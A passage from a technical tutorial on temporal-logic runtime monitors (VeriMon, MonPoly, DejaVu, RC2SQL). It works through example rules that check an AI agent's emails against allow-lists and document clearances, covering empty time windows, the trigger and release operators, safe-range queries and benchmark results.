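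### Windows that exclude the present

The window `[0,1h]` always contains the present time point, so `PAST ALWAYS[0,1h] listed(a)` can be true only of addresses listed now. Its table is finite, and the infinite table appears only in the expansion.

If the window excludes the present, the formula itself can have an infinite table. Suppose changes to the directory reach the log up to ten minutes late, and the operator decides to ignore the last ten minutes:

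```
send(a) AND NOT PAST ALWAYS[10m,1h] listed(a)
```

Five minutes into the session, the window contains no time points. Any condition on every time point in an empty window is true, which logicians call *vacuous truth*. `PAST ALWAYS[10m,1h] listed(a)` is therefore true of Eve and of every other string, so the monitor reports no violations in the first ten minutes of a session. The same happens after a pause of more than an hour, because all earlier time points are too old for the window.

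Whether vacuous truth is dangerous depends on what the table lists. Huerta y Munive gives two examples from other fields. A shipping company looks for vaccine packages that are still usable on arrival because they were not in transit for the whole of a critical period. A bank looks for payments that succeeded half an hour after five minutes of failed attempts.

| Formula, simplified | Table lists | Effect of an empty window |
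|---|---|---|
| `send(a) AND NOT PAST ALWAYS[10m,1h] listed(a)` | forbidden emails | the monitor misses every violation |
| `arrived(x) AND NOT PAST ALWAYS[n,m] travelling(x)` | usable packages | no package counts as usable |
| `paid(p,s,r) AND PAST ALWAYS[30m,34m] failed(p,s,r)` | suspicious payments | every payment counts as suspicious |

The vaccine formula errs on the side of caution and the bank's formula raises false alarms, but the email rule stops protecting anyone. The remedy is to require that the address was listed at least once in the window:

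```
(ONCE[10m,1h] listed(a)) AND PAST ALWAYS[10m,1h] listed(a)
```

If the window contains a time point, the first part follows from the second, so including it changes nothing. If the window is empty, no address qualifies and every email is a violation.

This formula still contains `PAST ALWAYS`, which a monitor has to expand. Huerta y Munive quotes a replacement from a 2021 thesis by Nico Hauser that needs no unguarded negation. For this window it reads:

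```
(ONCE[10m,1h) listed(a)) AND NOT ONCE[10m,1h)
  (((ONCE[0,1h) listed(a)) OR EVENTUALLY[0,1h) listed(a))
   AND NOT listed(a))
```

The address must have been listed at some time point in the window, and at no time point in the window may it have been off the list but listed less than an hour before or after. The `OR` limits the last negation to finitely many candidates. Huerta y Munive presents this as an equivalence, but the two sides differ when the window is empty, because `PAST ALWAYS` is then true of everything and the replacement is true of nothing. This difference is welcome for an allow-list. The drawback is that the `EVENTUALLY` again makes the monitor wait before giving a verdict.

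### Trigger and release

Huerta y Munive's own solution avoids the expansion. He adds two operators to VeriMon, *trigger* for the past and *release* for the future:

- `φ TRIGGER[I] ψ` is true at i if, for every time point j ≤ i such that τ(i) − τ(j) lies in I, ψ is true at j or φ is true at some k with j < k ≤ i.
- `φ RELEASE[I] ψ` is true at i if, for every time point j ≥ i such that τ(j) − τ(i) lies in I, ψ is true at j or φ is true at some k with i ≤ k < j.

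`TRIGGER` requires ψ throughout the window, except at time points before an occurrence of φ. With `reviewed(a) TRIGGER[0,1h] listed(a)`, an address must have been on the list for the whole past hour or, if someone reviewed it during that hour, from the latest review onwards. If φ is always false, there are no exceptions, so `FALSE TRIGGER[I] ψ` means the same as `PAST ALWAYS[I] ψ`. Likewise, `FALSE RELEASE[I] ψ` means the same as `ALWAYS[I] ψ`.

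These operators are the *duals* of `SINCE` and `UNTIL`. `φ TRIGGER ψ` is equivalent to `NOT ((NOT φ) SINCE (NOT ψ))`, just as "always" is equivalent to "not once not". The rule about withdrawn addresses can also be written as `send(a) AND (withdrawn(a) TRIGGER NOT mentioned(a))`. A monitor with finite tables cannot use that version, because the right side of `TRIGGER` is an unguarded negation.

A separate `PAST ALWAYS` operator helps because the monitor can compute it without negation. The table for `PAST ALWAYS[0,1h] listed(a)` is the intersection of the tables for `listed(a)` at all time points in the window. If these are {ana, ben}, {ana, ben, cleo} and {ana, cleo}, the result is {ana}. This method takes more memory than the `SINCE` formula with `added` and `removed`, because the monitor stores a table for each timestamp in the window. With an allow-list of 500 addresses and one time point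 per second, an hour's window holds about 1.8 million rows, while the `SINCE` formula needs one row for each addition.

### Tables whose columns change

Intersecting tables doesn't work if the window is empty, because there are no tables to intersect and the formula is true for every value of a. Huerta y Munive represents this case with the table that monitors already use for a true formula without free variables, which has no columns and one empty row.

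The columns of a table can then differ from one time point to the next. Huerta y Munive calls the variables that can affect a formula's truth at a given time point its *dynamic free variables*. `PAST ALWAYS[10m,1h] listed(a)` has none in the first ten minutes, and `a` becomes one once the window contains a time point.

The dynamic free variables depend on the trace, but the monitor has to accept or reject a formula before it reads the trace. A recursive function therefore uses the formula alone to compute every set of columns that the formula's table might have. Huerta y Munive calls these the *safe sets of free variables*. The monitor accepts the formula if the function returns at least one set, even if that is only the empty set, ∅.

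| Formula | Possible sets of columns | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| `listed(a)` | {a} | accepted |
| `NOT listed(a)` | none | rejected |
| `PAST ALWAYS[0,1h] listed(a)` | {a} | accepted |
| `PAST ALWAYS[10m,1h] listed(a)` | ∅, {a} | accepted |
| `send(a) AND NOT PAST ALWAYS[10m,1h] listed(a)` | {a} | accepted |
| `override() OR listed(a)` | ∅, {a} | accepted |
| `recipient_ok(a) OR document_ok(d)` | none | rejected |
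| `ONCE PAST ALWAYS[10m,1h] listed(a)` | none | rejected |

For `AND NOT`, every possible set of columns on the right must be contained in every possible set on the left. The fifth row satisfies this rule, since ∅ and {a} are both contained in {a}. When the window is empty, the empty row on the right matches every email, so the anti-join removes them all. The monitor therefore reproduces the vacuous truth, and the operator still needs the additional `ONCE`.

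In an agent rule, `override()` could be an event that an administrator logs to lift the allow-list for the current time point. VeriMon's earlier test rejects `override() OR listed(a)` because the two sides have different columns. The new test accepts it, and the result is the table with the empty row if `override()` is true and the table for `listed(a)` otherwise. The new test still rejects an `OR` whose sides have different non-empty sets of columns, as the row with `recipient_ok(a)` and `document_ok(d)` shows.

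The last row fails because the right side of a `SINCE`, and therefore the formula after `ONCE`, must have the same columns at every time point. Huerta y Munive expects a more general union operation in the algorithm would remove this restriction.

In his version, the author has to write the constant `FALSE` in an unusual way. When the window excludes the present, both sides of `TRIGGER` must have the same free variables, so `PAST ALWAYS[10m,1h] listed(a)` becomes:

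```
(NOT a = a) TRIGGER[10m,1h] listed(a)
```

`NOT a = a` is false for every value of `a`, but it contains the variable `a`. If the formula after `PAST ALWAYS` has several variables, the left side needs one such part for each, joined by `AND`.

Huerta y Munive proved three results in Isabelle/HOL. First, the new test accepts every formula that the earlier tests accept, and it also accepts `PAST ALWAYS[1,2] p(x)`, which they reject. Second, the truth of a formula at a time point depends only on its dynamic free variables there, so the monitor can leave out the other columns. Third, the extended monitor outputs exactly the rows that make the formula true, with the dynamic free variables as columns. The correctness argument grew from about 1,000 lines to more than 3,000. The proof covers only the formula as written, so it doesn't rule out a rule that is vacuously true when its author didn't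 intend it to be.

DejaVu, a monitor for rules about the past, needs no such test because it can represent infinite sets.

### VeriMon's proof and its current version

VeriMon's proof rests on a definition of what a monitor should do. Schneider and Traytel published the first version of the proof in July 2019. Their definition has three main conditions on the rows that a monitor outputs after reading the beginning of a trace:

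- The monitor never retracts a row when it reads more of the trace.
- Every row it outputs makes the formula true, however the trace continues.
- If a row makes the formula true on every possible continuation, the monitor outputs it sooner or later.

In the log with the withdrawn address, the monitor can report the email to Ana at 70, and the user's new mention at 90 doesn't cancel the report. The last condition allows a delay, so the proof alone doesn't guarantee a verdict in time to block an email.

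*A Formally Verified, Optimized Monitor for Metric First-Order Dynamic Logic*, published in 2020, presents VeriMon+, which extends VeriMon to close all the gaps in expressiveness between it and MonPoly. VeriMon+ adds optimizations and aggregations such as sums. Its test also accepts a comparison such as `NOT m = u` after a formula that contains both variables, so the rule that the approver of a deletion must differ from the requester no longer needs the `same(u,u)` event.

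Hauser's thesis added trigger and release to VeriMon+, but in 2022 Huerta y Munive described that extension as unintegrated. He added the two operators to the oldest version of VeriMon, which lacks sums, recursive rules and regular expressions, and had only partly adapted his work to an old version of VeriMon+. Both men also worked with the tool's developers on *VeriMon*, a paper about its evolution by Basin, Dardinier and colleagues. The formula language in the Isabelle proofs of the extended version includes named definitions, aggregations and regular expressions over time points, but neither trigger nor release. It uses the 2019 condition for `SINCE`.

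With that version, an author can't directly use `PAST ALWAYS` for an allow-list. The formula with `added`, `removed` and `SINCE[1h,*)` passes both that version's test and MonPoly's, and needs no future operator.

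## "Send only to people cleared for every document read"

Most rules so far required a single earlier event, such as a mention or an approval. An agent that reads confidential documents needs a rule about all earlier events of one kind. Suppose the log records `read(d)` when the agent opens document d, and `cleared(a,d)` when an administrator allows address a to see d. The agent may write to a only if an administrator has cleared a for every document that the agent has read:

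```
ALWAYS FORALL a. (send(a) IMPLIES
  FORALL d. ((ONCE read(d)) IMPLIES ONCE cleared(a,d)))
```

### Finding the document that breaks the rule

The negation of "for every document" is "there is a document for which not", so the violation formula is:

```
send(a) AND EXISTS d. ((ONCE read(d)) AND NOT ONCE cleared(a,d))
```

This formula is safe-range because `send(a)` restricts a and `ONCE read(d)` restricts d, but MonPoly's test rejects it. Inside the `EXISTS`, a occurs only under the negation, so the inner table would have to pair each document the agent has read with every string not cleared for it.

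The guard `send(a)` doesn't contain d, so it can go inside `EXISTS d` without changing the meaning. Unlike in the approval rule, the `EXISTS` has no `NOT` before it, so one copy of the guard is enough. If the author also drops the `EXISTS`, the output names the document:

```
(send(a) AND ONCE read(d)) AND NOT ONCE cleared(a,d)
```

The following log tests the rule:

```
@0  cleared (ana, plan) cleared (ana, budget) cleared (ben, plan)
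@10 send (eve)
@20 read (plan)
@30 send (ben)
@40 read (budget)
@50 send (ana) send (ben)
```

Eve has no clearance, but the email at time point 1 breaks no rule, because the agent hasn't read anything yet. At time point 5, the join of `send(a)` with the documents read gives four rows, and the anti-join removes all but (ben, budget).

An author can write the monitorable version directly by putting both variables at the front of the rule and both conditions before `IMPLIES`, as in `(send(a) AND ONCE read(d)) IMPLIES ONCE cleared(a,d)`. MonPoly's `-negate` option turns this into the formula above.

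Some documents are open to everyone, such as a public web page. Nobody issues clearances for those, so without an exemption the agent could not write to anyone after reading one. If the log records `public(d)`, one more anti-join exempts them:

```
((send(a) AND ONCE read(d)) AND NOT (ONCE public(d)))
  AND NOT ONCE cleared(a,d)
```

Clearances that an administrator can revoke need `(NOT revoked(a,d)) SINCE cleared(a,d)` in place of `ONCE cleared(a,d)`. The variables satisfy MonPoly's conditions in both cases.

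The rule as written lets an administrator clear Ben for the budget after the agent has read it, as long as this happens before the email. A stricter policy might require the clearance to exist when the agent opens the document. The obvious formula has a negation under `ONCE`:

```
send(a) AND ONCE EXISTS d. (read(d) AND NOT ONCE cleared(a,d))
```

Now `send(a)` can't move inward, because the reading happened at an earlier time point than the email. The label `tp(k)` that helped with the rule about subordinates works here too:

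```
(send(a) AND ONCE (read(d) AND tp(k))) AND NOT
  ONCE ((read(d) AND ONCE cleared(a,d)) AND tp(k))
```

The label `tp(k)` lets the monitor check each reading against the clearances that existed at that moment. Without it, the agent could open the budget, wait until an administrator clears Ben, open the budget again and then write to him, because the later reading would hide the earlier one.

### Which recipients are allowed now?

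A monitor reports a forbidden email after the agent has tried to send it. An agent that plans its work could use the same rule earlier, by asking whom it may write to at the moment. The question is the inner part of the rule, with a as its free variable:

```
FORALL d. ((ONCE read(d)) IMPLIES ONCE cleared(a,d))
```

On the log above, its answer changes from infinite to finite:

| Time points | Documents read | Permitted recipients |
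|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | none | every value |
| 2 and 3 | plan | ana, ben |
| 4 and 5 | plan, budget | ana |

Before the agent has read any documents, every string vacuously satisfies the condition on documents, because there are none to check. Once it has read one, only people cleared for that document can qualify, and there are finitely many of them. The vacuous case is harmless in this rule because an agent that has read nothing has nothing to leak.

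The formula is not domain-independent, because its answer at time point 0 is the whole domain. It therefore has no safe-range version, and a syntactic test correctly rejects it. But from time point 2 onwards, the answer is a list the agent could use. Raszyk and colleagues call a query *relatively safe* on a database if its answer on that database is finite. A program can decide relative safety, because it concerns only one given database, but can't decide domain independence, which concerns all databases.

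An author can avoid the problem by asking a narrower question. If the log records the user's contacts, this formula lists the contacts to whom the agent may write:

```
(ONCE contact(a)) AND NOT EXISTS d.
  (((ONCE contact(a)) AND ONCE read(d)) AND NOT ONCE cleared(a,d))
```

The formula is monitorable, its answer is always finite, and it is enough for many agents. But the answer doesn't show when there is currently no restriction, and it leaves out anyone who has the clearances but isn't a contact.

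The exact question needs a different kind of procedure. Database theorists call a class of queries *capturable* if an algorithm can take any query in the class, a domain and a database, decide whether the answer is finite and, if so, list it. Avron and Hirshfeld introduced this definition in 1991 because an earlier one by Kifer covered only domain-independent queries. Adding a few new symbols to the active domain, the exact but slow method from the discussion of domain independence, makes all first-order queries capturable. For infinite domains, Raszyk and colleagues get the same result with ordinary operations on finite tables by translating any query into two safe-range queries. The first has no free variables and is true exactly when the answer is infinite, and the second computes the answer whenever it is finite.

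### The two queries for the recipient question

The translation can be done by hand here. Write `r(d)` for the stored table of `ONCE read(d)` and `c(a,d)` for that of `ONCE cleared(a,d)`. Both are finite, so the question becomes an ordinary database query:

```
NOT EXISTS d. (r(d) AND NOT c(a,d))
```

The bound variable `d` has the guard `r(d)`, but the free variable `a` has none. The construction checks whether `a` occurs in the table `c`.

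- If a occurs there, it is one of finitely many candidates, and the query can check each of them. The condition `EXISTS e. c(a,e)` expresses this.
- If a does not occur there, `c(a,d)` is false for every d. Replacing it by `FALSE` leaves `NOT EXISTS d. (r(d) AND NOT FALSE)`, which simplifies to `NOT EXISTS d. r(d)`. The variable a has disappeared, so all such values get the same verdict.

There are always infinitely many values outside the table. If `NOT EXISTS d. r(d)` is true, they are all permitted and the answer is infinite. If it is false, none of them is permitted, and the candidates from the table give the complete answer. Back in MFOTL, the query that decides whether the answer is infinite is:

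```
NOT EXISTS d. ONCE read(d)
```

The query that lists the recipients keeps the guard outside the negation and has another copy inside, as relational algebra normal form requires:

```
(EXISTS e. ONCE cleared(a,e)) AND NOT EXISTS d.
  (((EXISTS e. ONCE cleared(a,e)) AND ONCE read(d))
   AND NOT ONCE cleared(a,d))
```

Both formulas pass MonPoly's test. The first is true at time points 0 and 1, so the agent may write to anyone. From time point 2 on, the first is false, and the second returns Ana and Ben, then only Ana.

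The agent must check the yes-or-no query first. At time point 0, the listing formula returns Ana and Ben because they have clearances, although Eve is also permitted. Relying on the list alone can cause a worse mistake with other rules. Suppose the agent may write to anyone the user has not blocked, and asks for the permitted recipients with `NOT ONCE blocked(a)`. This formula translates to the pair `FALSE` and `TRUE`, so the listing query is always empty and the answer is always infinite. An agent that read only the list would conclude that it may write to nobody.

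Opening another document can remove permitted recipients but never add any. An agent at time point 3 can join its list of permitted recipients with the people cleared for the budget, see that only Ana would remain, and write to Ben before opening the budget.

### Equalities and unguarded quantifiers

A value can also enter the answer by being equal to another variable. Suppose that users may always have the agent write to themselves. If `user(u)` gives the address of the person making the current request, the permitted pairs of user and recipient are:

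```
user(u) AND (a = u OR NOT EXISTS d. (r(d) AND NOT c(a,d)))
```

The recipient a may occur in `c`, be equal to u, or be neither. The listing query therefore has two alternatives. One adds the guard `EXISTS e. c(a,e)` to the original formula. The other replaces a by u, which makes the bracket true, and leaves `user(u) AND a = u`. The remaining case makes both `a = u` and `c(a,d)` false, and gives the yes-or-no query:

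```
EXISTS u. (user(u) AND NOT EXISTS d. r(d))
```

Hull and Su published this division into three cases in 1994. For the values that occur in the data, they used the whole active domain. Raszyk and colleagues take candidates only from the tables that the formula applies to the variable, and they consider only the equalities that occur in the formula.

Their translation handles quantifiers first, working from the inside out. If x has no guard in `EXISTS x. φ`, the translation replaces the formula with a disjunction of the same three cases: x comes from the data, x equals another variable, or x is new. In the last case, it sets the atoms for x to `FALSE` and drops x, because an infinite domain always contains a new value. After this step, every quantifier has a guard. The translation then treats each unguarded free variable as above and collects the cases with new values in the yes-or-no query.

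The method works only if the domain is infinite. If an agent can send only within a company of 50 people, the correct answer at time point 0 is 50 addresses, but the translation gives "infinite". In that case, the rule's author should log the company's addresses and use them as a guard.

### Suspicious brands

Raszyk and colleagues explain the choice of guards with an online shop. The shop has a table of brands, a table of the products each brand sells, and a table of reviews, each with a product, a user and a score. They call a brand suspicious if some user has given all its products the same score:

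```
brand(b) AND EXISTS u, s.
  FORALL p. (sells(b,p) IMPLIES review(p,u,s))
```

The query's structure resembles that of the clearance rule, with a brand's products in place of the documents and a user-score pair (u, s) in place of the recipient. The query is domain-independent, but a monitor or database that evaluates it from the inside out needs a finite list of candidate pairs. Raszyk and colleagues call the subquery that supplies such candidates a *generator*.

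Suppose Acorn sells a kettle and a lamp, Birch sells a mug and a vase, and Cedar sells nothing yet. Kim gave the kettle, the lamp and the vase 5 points each, and Lee gave the mug 4 points. With the pairs of user and score that occur together in a review as the generator, the evaluation runs as follows:

| Step | Rows |
|---|---|
| pairs from the reviews | (kim, 5), (lee, 4) |
| each pair with each brand and product, if that review is missing | (kim, 5, birch, mug), (lee, 4, acorn, kettle), (lee, 4, acorn, lamp), (lee, 4, birch, vase) |
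| each pair with each brand, if no review is missing | (kim, 5, acorn), (kim, 5, cedar), (lee, 4, cedar) |
| suspicious brands | acorn, cedar |

Cedar is in the result because it has no products, so any condition on all its products is vacuously true. The full query adds brands without products separately so that they appear even if the review table is empty.

Van Gelder and Topor's earlier method for evaluable formulas restricts u and s separately. Its generator combines every user with every score, which adds (kim, 4) and (lee, 5) to the candidates here. The result is still correct, but the tables are larger. Raszyk and colleagues warn against using the larger generator in only one step. If the step that looks for missing reviews omits (kim, 4) but the next step includes it, no missing review can eliminate the pair. Birch would then count as suspicious because of a score that Kim never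 gave.

With many users, the paired generator can lead to a much smaller join than the separate generators. In one of the article's examples, m users each review all n products, every product has a different brand, and each user always gives a score that nobody else gives. The separate generators lead to a join with n·m² rows, and the paired generator to one with n·m rows. With a thousand products and a thousand users, that is a billion rows against a million.

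If the shop also wants the names of the users responsible, it can leave u free:

```
brand(b) AND EXISTS s.
  FORALL p. (sells(b,p) IMPLIES review(p,u,s))
```

A brand like Cedar now makes the answer infinite, since every possible user has given all of its products the same score. Van Gelder and Topor's method doesn't accept this query. The new translation gives a yes-or-no query that asks whether some brand has no products:

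```
EXISTS b. (brand(b) AND NOT EXISTS p. sells(b,p))
```

With Cedar in the table, the shop learns that the answer is infinite. Without Cedar, the listing query returns Acorn with Kim.

### Counting instead of joining

In the recipient question, the listing query pairs every person who has a clearance with every document read. With 10,000 people and 50 documents, that is 500,000 rows, even if only three people have clearances for all 50. Raszyk and colleagues prove a general bound on the running time that also contains this product.

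For such queries they add an optimization based on earlier work by Claußen and others. It counts the documents the agent has read, counts how many of them each person has a clearance for, and keeps the people whose count equals the total. At time point 5 of the log, the agent has read two documents. Ana has clearances for both and Ben for one, so only Ana remains. This method looks only at the clearances for documents the agent has read, instead of at all possible pairs.

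### RC2SQL and its tests

Raszyk and colleagues implemented the translation as RC2SQL, a program of about 1,000 lines of OCaml. It turns a query into two SQL queries that an ordinary database can run. SQL doesn't allow tables without columns, so the yes-or-no query uses an auxiliary table with one row. When several generators are possible, the program uses a tiny sample database to estimate how much computation each would need. The translation itself took less than a second in every test.

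Random queries on random data make a poor test because part of the query often returns an empty table, which makes the rest trivial. The researchers built a benchmark generator called Data Golf, named after regex golf, a game in which players look for a pattern that matches one list of words and none of another. Data Golf takes a query, a set of rows that the answer must contain and a set that it must not contain, and builds a database that gives such an answer. In this database, every part of the query, and the negation of every part, is true of at least as many rows as the smaller of the two sets contains. Data Golf works only for queries that meet certain conditions, such as using no table twice.

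The main tests used ten random queries and five database sizes, with a limit of 300 seconds per run on a laptop processor. Five further queries had the form "P, and for all x and y, if Q then R", like the recipient question with an extra condition. Data Golf generated some databases that gave these queries infinite answers and others that gave finite answers. The last tests ran the shop queries on real Amazon data, with 147,194 reviews of 1,548 gift cards and 1,512,530 reviews of 120,400 musical instruments. The brand table contained only brands with at least three products, so no brand counted as suspicious merely because it had no products.

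The table gives running times in seconds. RC2SQL used the PostgreSQL database, as did Van Gelder and Topor's method. DDD is a library that represents sets, including infinite ones, as compressed graphs. The last column gives times for a variant of MonPoly that represents these sets as automata. A dash means the method doesn't accept the query.

| Test | RC2SQL | Van Gelder and Topor | DDD | MonPoly with automata |
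|---|---|---|---|---|
| ten queries, sets of 500 rows | 0.1–0.3 | 0.2–15.6 | 1.2–17.9, one crash | 10.2–103.3 |
| ten queries, sets of 20,000 rows | 0.5–2.2 | 1.0–3.0, four timeouts | all timeouts | all timeouts |
| five queries, infinite answers | 0.5 | – | 32.4–81.6 | about 175, three timeouts |
| five queries, finite answers | 0.5–1.5 | – | 31.9–68.6 | 160.0–299.1, two timeouts |
| suspicious brands, gift cards | 1.6 | 1.9 | 61.3 | timeout |
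| suspicious brands, instruments | 8.4 | 10.0 | timeout | timeout |
| brands with users, gift cards | 2.5 | – | 61.0 | timeout |
| brands with users, instruments | 11.9 | – | timeout | timeout |

On the largest sets, which had 120,000 rows, RC2SQL took between 2.8 and 14.1 seconds on the ten queries. The method that adds new symbols to the active domain exceeded the time limit in every experiment, including the one with 500 rows.

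The comparison is uneven when answers are infinite, because RC2SQL reports only that the answer is infinite, while DDD and the automata produce a finite description that a program can process further. The researchers also wrote their own versions of Van Gelder and Topor's method and the method with new symbols because they found no public implementation of either.

The counting optimization made no clear difference to RC2SQL on the ten random queries. On the suspicious-brands query, it cut the time for gift cards from 132.9 to 1.6 seconds, and without it the query timed out for instruments. Two of the five queries shaped like the recipient question also timed out without it when their answers were finite. Counting also removed most of the inefficiency in Van Gelder and Topor's version of the suspicious-brands query. The choice of generator mattered more for a harder query that accepts either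 the same score or the same review text for each product. RC2SQL answered that query in 4.9 seconds for gift cards and 51.3 for instruments, while Van Gelder and Topor's method timed out on both.

A single agent session has a few hundred events, so any of these methods might be fast enough for the recipient question. RC2SQL's speed would matter to a company that checks the clearances of all its staff against all the documents its agents have read.

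### The proof and its limits

Raszyk and Traytel verified in Isabelle/HOL that the two queries are safe-range and give the right answers. The proof doesn't cover the bound on the running time or the later steps that produce SQL. It uncovered an error in the first version of the method. Raszyk, Basin and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Relational Calculus Query Evaluation*, attached all the equalities of a case to the rest of the formula as one block, as in:

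```
r(x) AND (x = y AND y = z)
```

The block by itself restricts no variable, so the result is not safe-range, although the method promised that it would be. The corrected version adds the equalities one at a time, starting with one that shares a variable with the formula so far:

```
(r(x) AND x = y) AND y = z
```

Now `r(x)` restricts x, `x = y` passes the restriction to y, and `y = z` passes it to z. The researchers' program had already given correct results, because its later steps repaired the faulty form.

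The verified translation covers only formulas without temporal operators. It worked for the recipient question because `ONCE` stood directly before events, whose tables are always finite. But a temporal operator can also stand before a formula whose answer may be infinite. Suppose recipients stay permitted for ten minutes after the agent reads a document that rules them out. The violation formula is then `send(a) AND NOT ONCE[0,10m] φ`, where φ is the recipient question. The table for φ is infinite until the agent first reads a document.

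For this rule, the two queries still suffice. When the answer to φ is infinite, it contains every value without exception, so φ is equivalent to "a is on the list, or the agent has read nothing". With `OnList(a)` as a named definition for the listing query, the violation formula becomes:

```
(send(a) AND NOT (ONCE[0,10m] OnList(a))) AND NOT
  ONCE[0,10m] NOT EXISTS d. ONCE read(d)
```

The same step fails if an infinite answer has exceptions. In `send(a) AND ONCE[0,10m] NOT blocked(a)`, the answer to `NOT blocked(a)` is infinite at every time point, but the missing values can differ from one time point to the next. Marking the answer as infinite doesn't record which values are missing. This formula can be rewritten as the equivalent `send(a) AND NOT PAST ALWAYS[0,10m] blocked(a)`, which Huerta y Munive's extension of VeriMon accepts. For arbitrary combinations, the monitor would need a way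 to track the exceptions over time.

Raszyk's 2022 ETH Zurich thesis, *Efficient, Expressive, and Verified Temporal Query Evaluation*, took up the general problem of evaluating any MFOTL formula with finite tables, starting with the case without temporal operators. The journal article on the translation, published in December 2023, covers only that case. Its plans for further work include inequalities, tables with duplicate rows, and aggregations such as sums, but don't mention time. Anyone who wants MonPoly to answer the recipient question therefore has to derive the two formulas by hand, as above.

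## Monitors that accept any use of negation

MonPoly and VeriMon store a set by listing its rows, so rule authors have to rewrite formulas until every table is finite. A monitor that stores sets in another form can evaluate a rule as first written. DejaVu stores sets as decision diagrams, and the original version of MonPoly's algorithm stores them as automata. A monitor can also keep ordinary values and limit what a quantifier may range over.

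### How DejaVu stores an infinite set

Havelund, Peled and Ulus present DejaVu, a monitor for rules about the past, in *First Order Temporal Logic Monitoring with BDDs*. DejaVu's `ONCE`, `SINCE` and `PREV` operators mean the same as MonPoly's but are written with different symbols.

DejaVu gives each new value the next free binary number and stores sets of these numbers instead of the values. In the log where a user mentions Ana and the agent writes to Ana and then to Eve, Ana gets the two-bit number 00 and Eve gets 01, while 10 and 11 remain free.

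A set of addresses is then a function from codes to yes or no, and a *binary decision diagram*, or BDD, stores such a function as a graph. Each node tests one bit and has an edge for 0 and an edge for 1. Each edge leads to another node or to a leaf, which is 1 if the code belongs to the set and 0 otherwise. The graph merges identical parts and omits any test whose outcome makes no difference. The diagram for {ana} tests the first bit, then the second if the first is 0, and reaches the leaf 1 only if both are 0.

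To complement a set, DejaVu swaps the two leaves. The bare negation that MonPoly rejects is therefore as easy to store as the set of mentioned addresses:

| Code | Value | `ONCE mentioned(a)` | `NOT ONCE mentioned(a)` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | ana | 1 | 0 |
| 01 | eve, from time point 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | free | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | free | 0 | 1 |

The last column is already correct at time point 0, before Eve has a code. Every free code stands for all the values that haven't occurred yet, and Havelund and colleagues prove that DejaVu's operations always give the free codes the same entry. When Eve appears and is assigned the code 01, she is already in the complement.

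The rule itself needs no violation formula:

```
FORALL a. (send(a) IMPLIES ONCE mentioned(a))
```

At time point 2, `send(a)` is true only for code 01, and `ONCE mentioned(a)` is true only for code 00. The implication is therefore false for 01, which makes the `FORALL` false, and DejaVu reports a violation. To process the next event, DejaVu keeps only the diagrams from the current time point, because `φ SINCE ψ` is true at a time point if ψ is true there, or if φ is true there and `φ SINCE ψ` was true at the previous time point.

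Zingg, Krstić and colleagues point out in *Verified First-Order Monitoring with Recursive Rules* that DejaVu accepts only formulas without free variables. In `NOT ONCE mentioned(a)`, the variable `a` is free, so the formula can be part of a rule but not a whole rule. Putting `EXISTS a.` in front makes it a whole rule, but one that means some value has never been mentioned, which is always true in an infinite domain.

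The monitor reserves the code 11…11, the last in the order, for unseen values. Without this rule, if a monitor had only one bit and the user had mentioned two addresses, both codes would be in the set. The complement would be empty, and `EXISTS a. NOT ONCE mentioned(a)` would wrongly come out false. If the monitor runs out of other codes, it can add a bit at the front. Old codes get a 0 there and keep their entries, and all codes that begin with 1 copy the entry of the old 11…11.

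Two additions change which values a quantifier covers. For a finite domain, such as a company with 50 addresses, the monitor restricts the quantifier to the first 50 codes. This gives the right answer in a case where the two-query translation doesn't. `seen(a)` restricts a variable to values that have occurred in the trace. For example, `EXISTS a. (seen(a) AND NOT ONCE mentioned(a))` is true once the agent has written to Eve.

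### A rule that DejaVu can check without a delay

Each column of a relation has its own group of bits. The diagram for `recipient_ok(a) OR document_ok(d)` tests the bits of both columns, and a pair belongs to the set if either value qualifies, so the two sides of an `OR` can have different columns. These monitors can also compare variables with `=`, so the rule that an approver must differ from the requester works as first written.

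DejaVu's strongest case is the rule that approvals by the requester's own subordinates don't count. MonPoly needed either a future operator, which could delay the verdict by a week, or a label for each approval. In DejaVu the rule can stay close to the English:

```
FORALL u. FORALL f. (delete(u,f) IMPLIES ONCE EXISTS m.
  (approve(m,f) AND NOT ((NOT left(m,u)) SINCE joined(m,u))))
```

Here `joined(m,u)` and `left(m,u)` record when m starts and stops reporting to u. The log has to contain these changes instead of the whole staff list at each time point, because DejaVu allows only one event of each name per time point. (A user message that names two addresses must become two time points for the same reason.)

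| Time point | Event | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | `joined(ben,ana)` | satisfied |
| 1 | `approve(ben,plan)` | satisfied |
| 2 | `left(ben,ana)` | satisfied |
| 3 | `delete(cleo,plan)` | satisfied |
| 4 | `delete(ana,plan)` | violated |

At time point 1, the part after `ONCE` is true for the plan with any requester except Ana. Cleo has no code yet, but the free codes represent her, so her deletion is permitted two events later. Ana's deletion is a violation because Ben reported to her when he approved the plan, even though he has since left her team.

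DejaVu can't state every rule this way. It has no future operators, so it can't directly express "delete every download within an hour". It can efficiently test whether two values are equal, but not whether one is smaller, because it assigns codes in the order in which values appear. If a payment of 900 comes before one of 20, then 900 has the smaller code. DejaVu therefore can't handle the limit of $500 a day for each payee.

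The first version did not support time windows such as `ONCE[0,10m]`. Havelund and Peled (2020) added them in *First-Order Timed Runtime Verification Using BDDs*. The monitor can also run out of memory during a long execution with many distinct values. *BDDs on the run* presents an automatic method for discarding values that can no longer affect the verdict.

### Relations as automata

The general algorithm in the 2008 paper by Basin and colleagues stores each relation as a finite automaton, a machine that reads a word letter by letter and accepts or rejects it depending on the state it ends in. Finite tables are only a special case. An automaton for the set {ana} needs five states: one for each of the prefixes "", "a", "an" and "ana", and one for all words that aren't prefixes of "ana". Only the state for "ana" accepts. Swapping the accepting and rejecting states gives the complement, which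 accepts every word except "ana", including "eve".

For a relation with two columns, the automaton reads both words in parallel and pads the shorter one, so it reads (ana, plan) as (a,p), (n,l), (a,a), (#,n). Automata can also represent the results of `AND` and `EXISTS`, so they can represent the answer to any first-order formula over such relations. The updates for `SINCE` and `UNTIL` work as they do for tables, with row ages as another column.

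Basin and colleagues show this on the rule that a value stored in one program variable must reach another within a time limit:

```
in(x) IMPLIES EVENTUALLY[0,6) out(x)
```

The left side of `EVENTUALLY` is always true. The monitor records the stretches of time points over which it holds for every natural number x, and this relation is infinite. In the paper's example, the value 3 enters at time 6 and never comes out, so the set of violations at that time point is just {3}.

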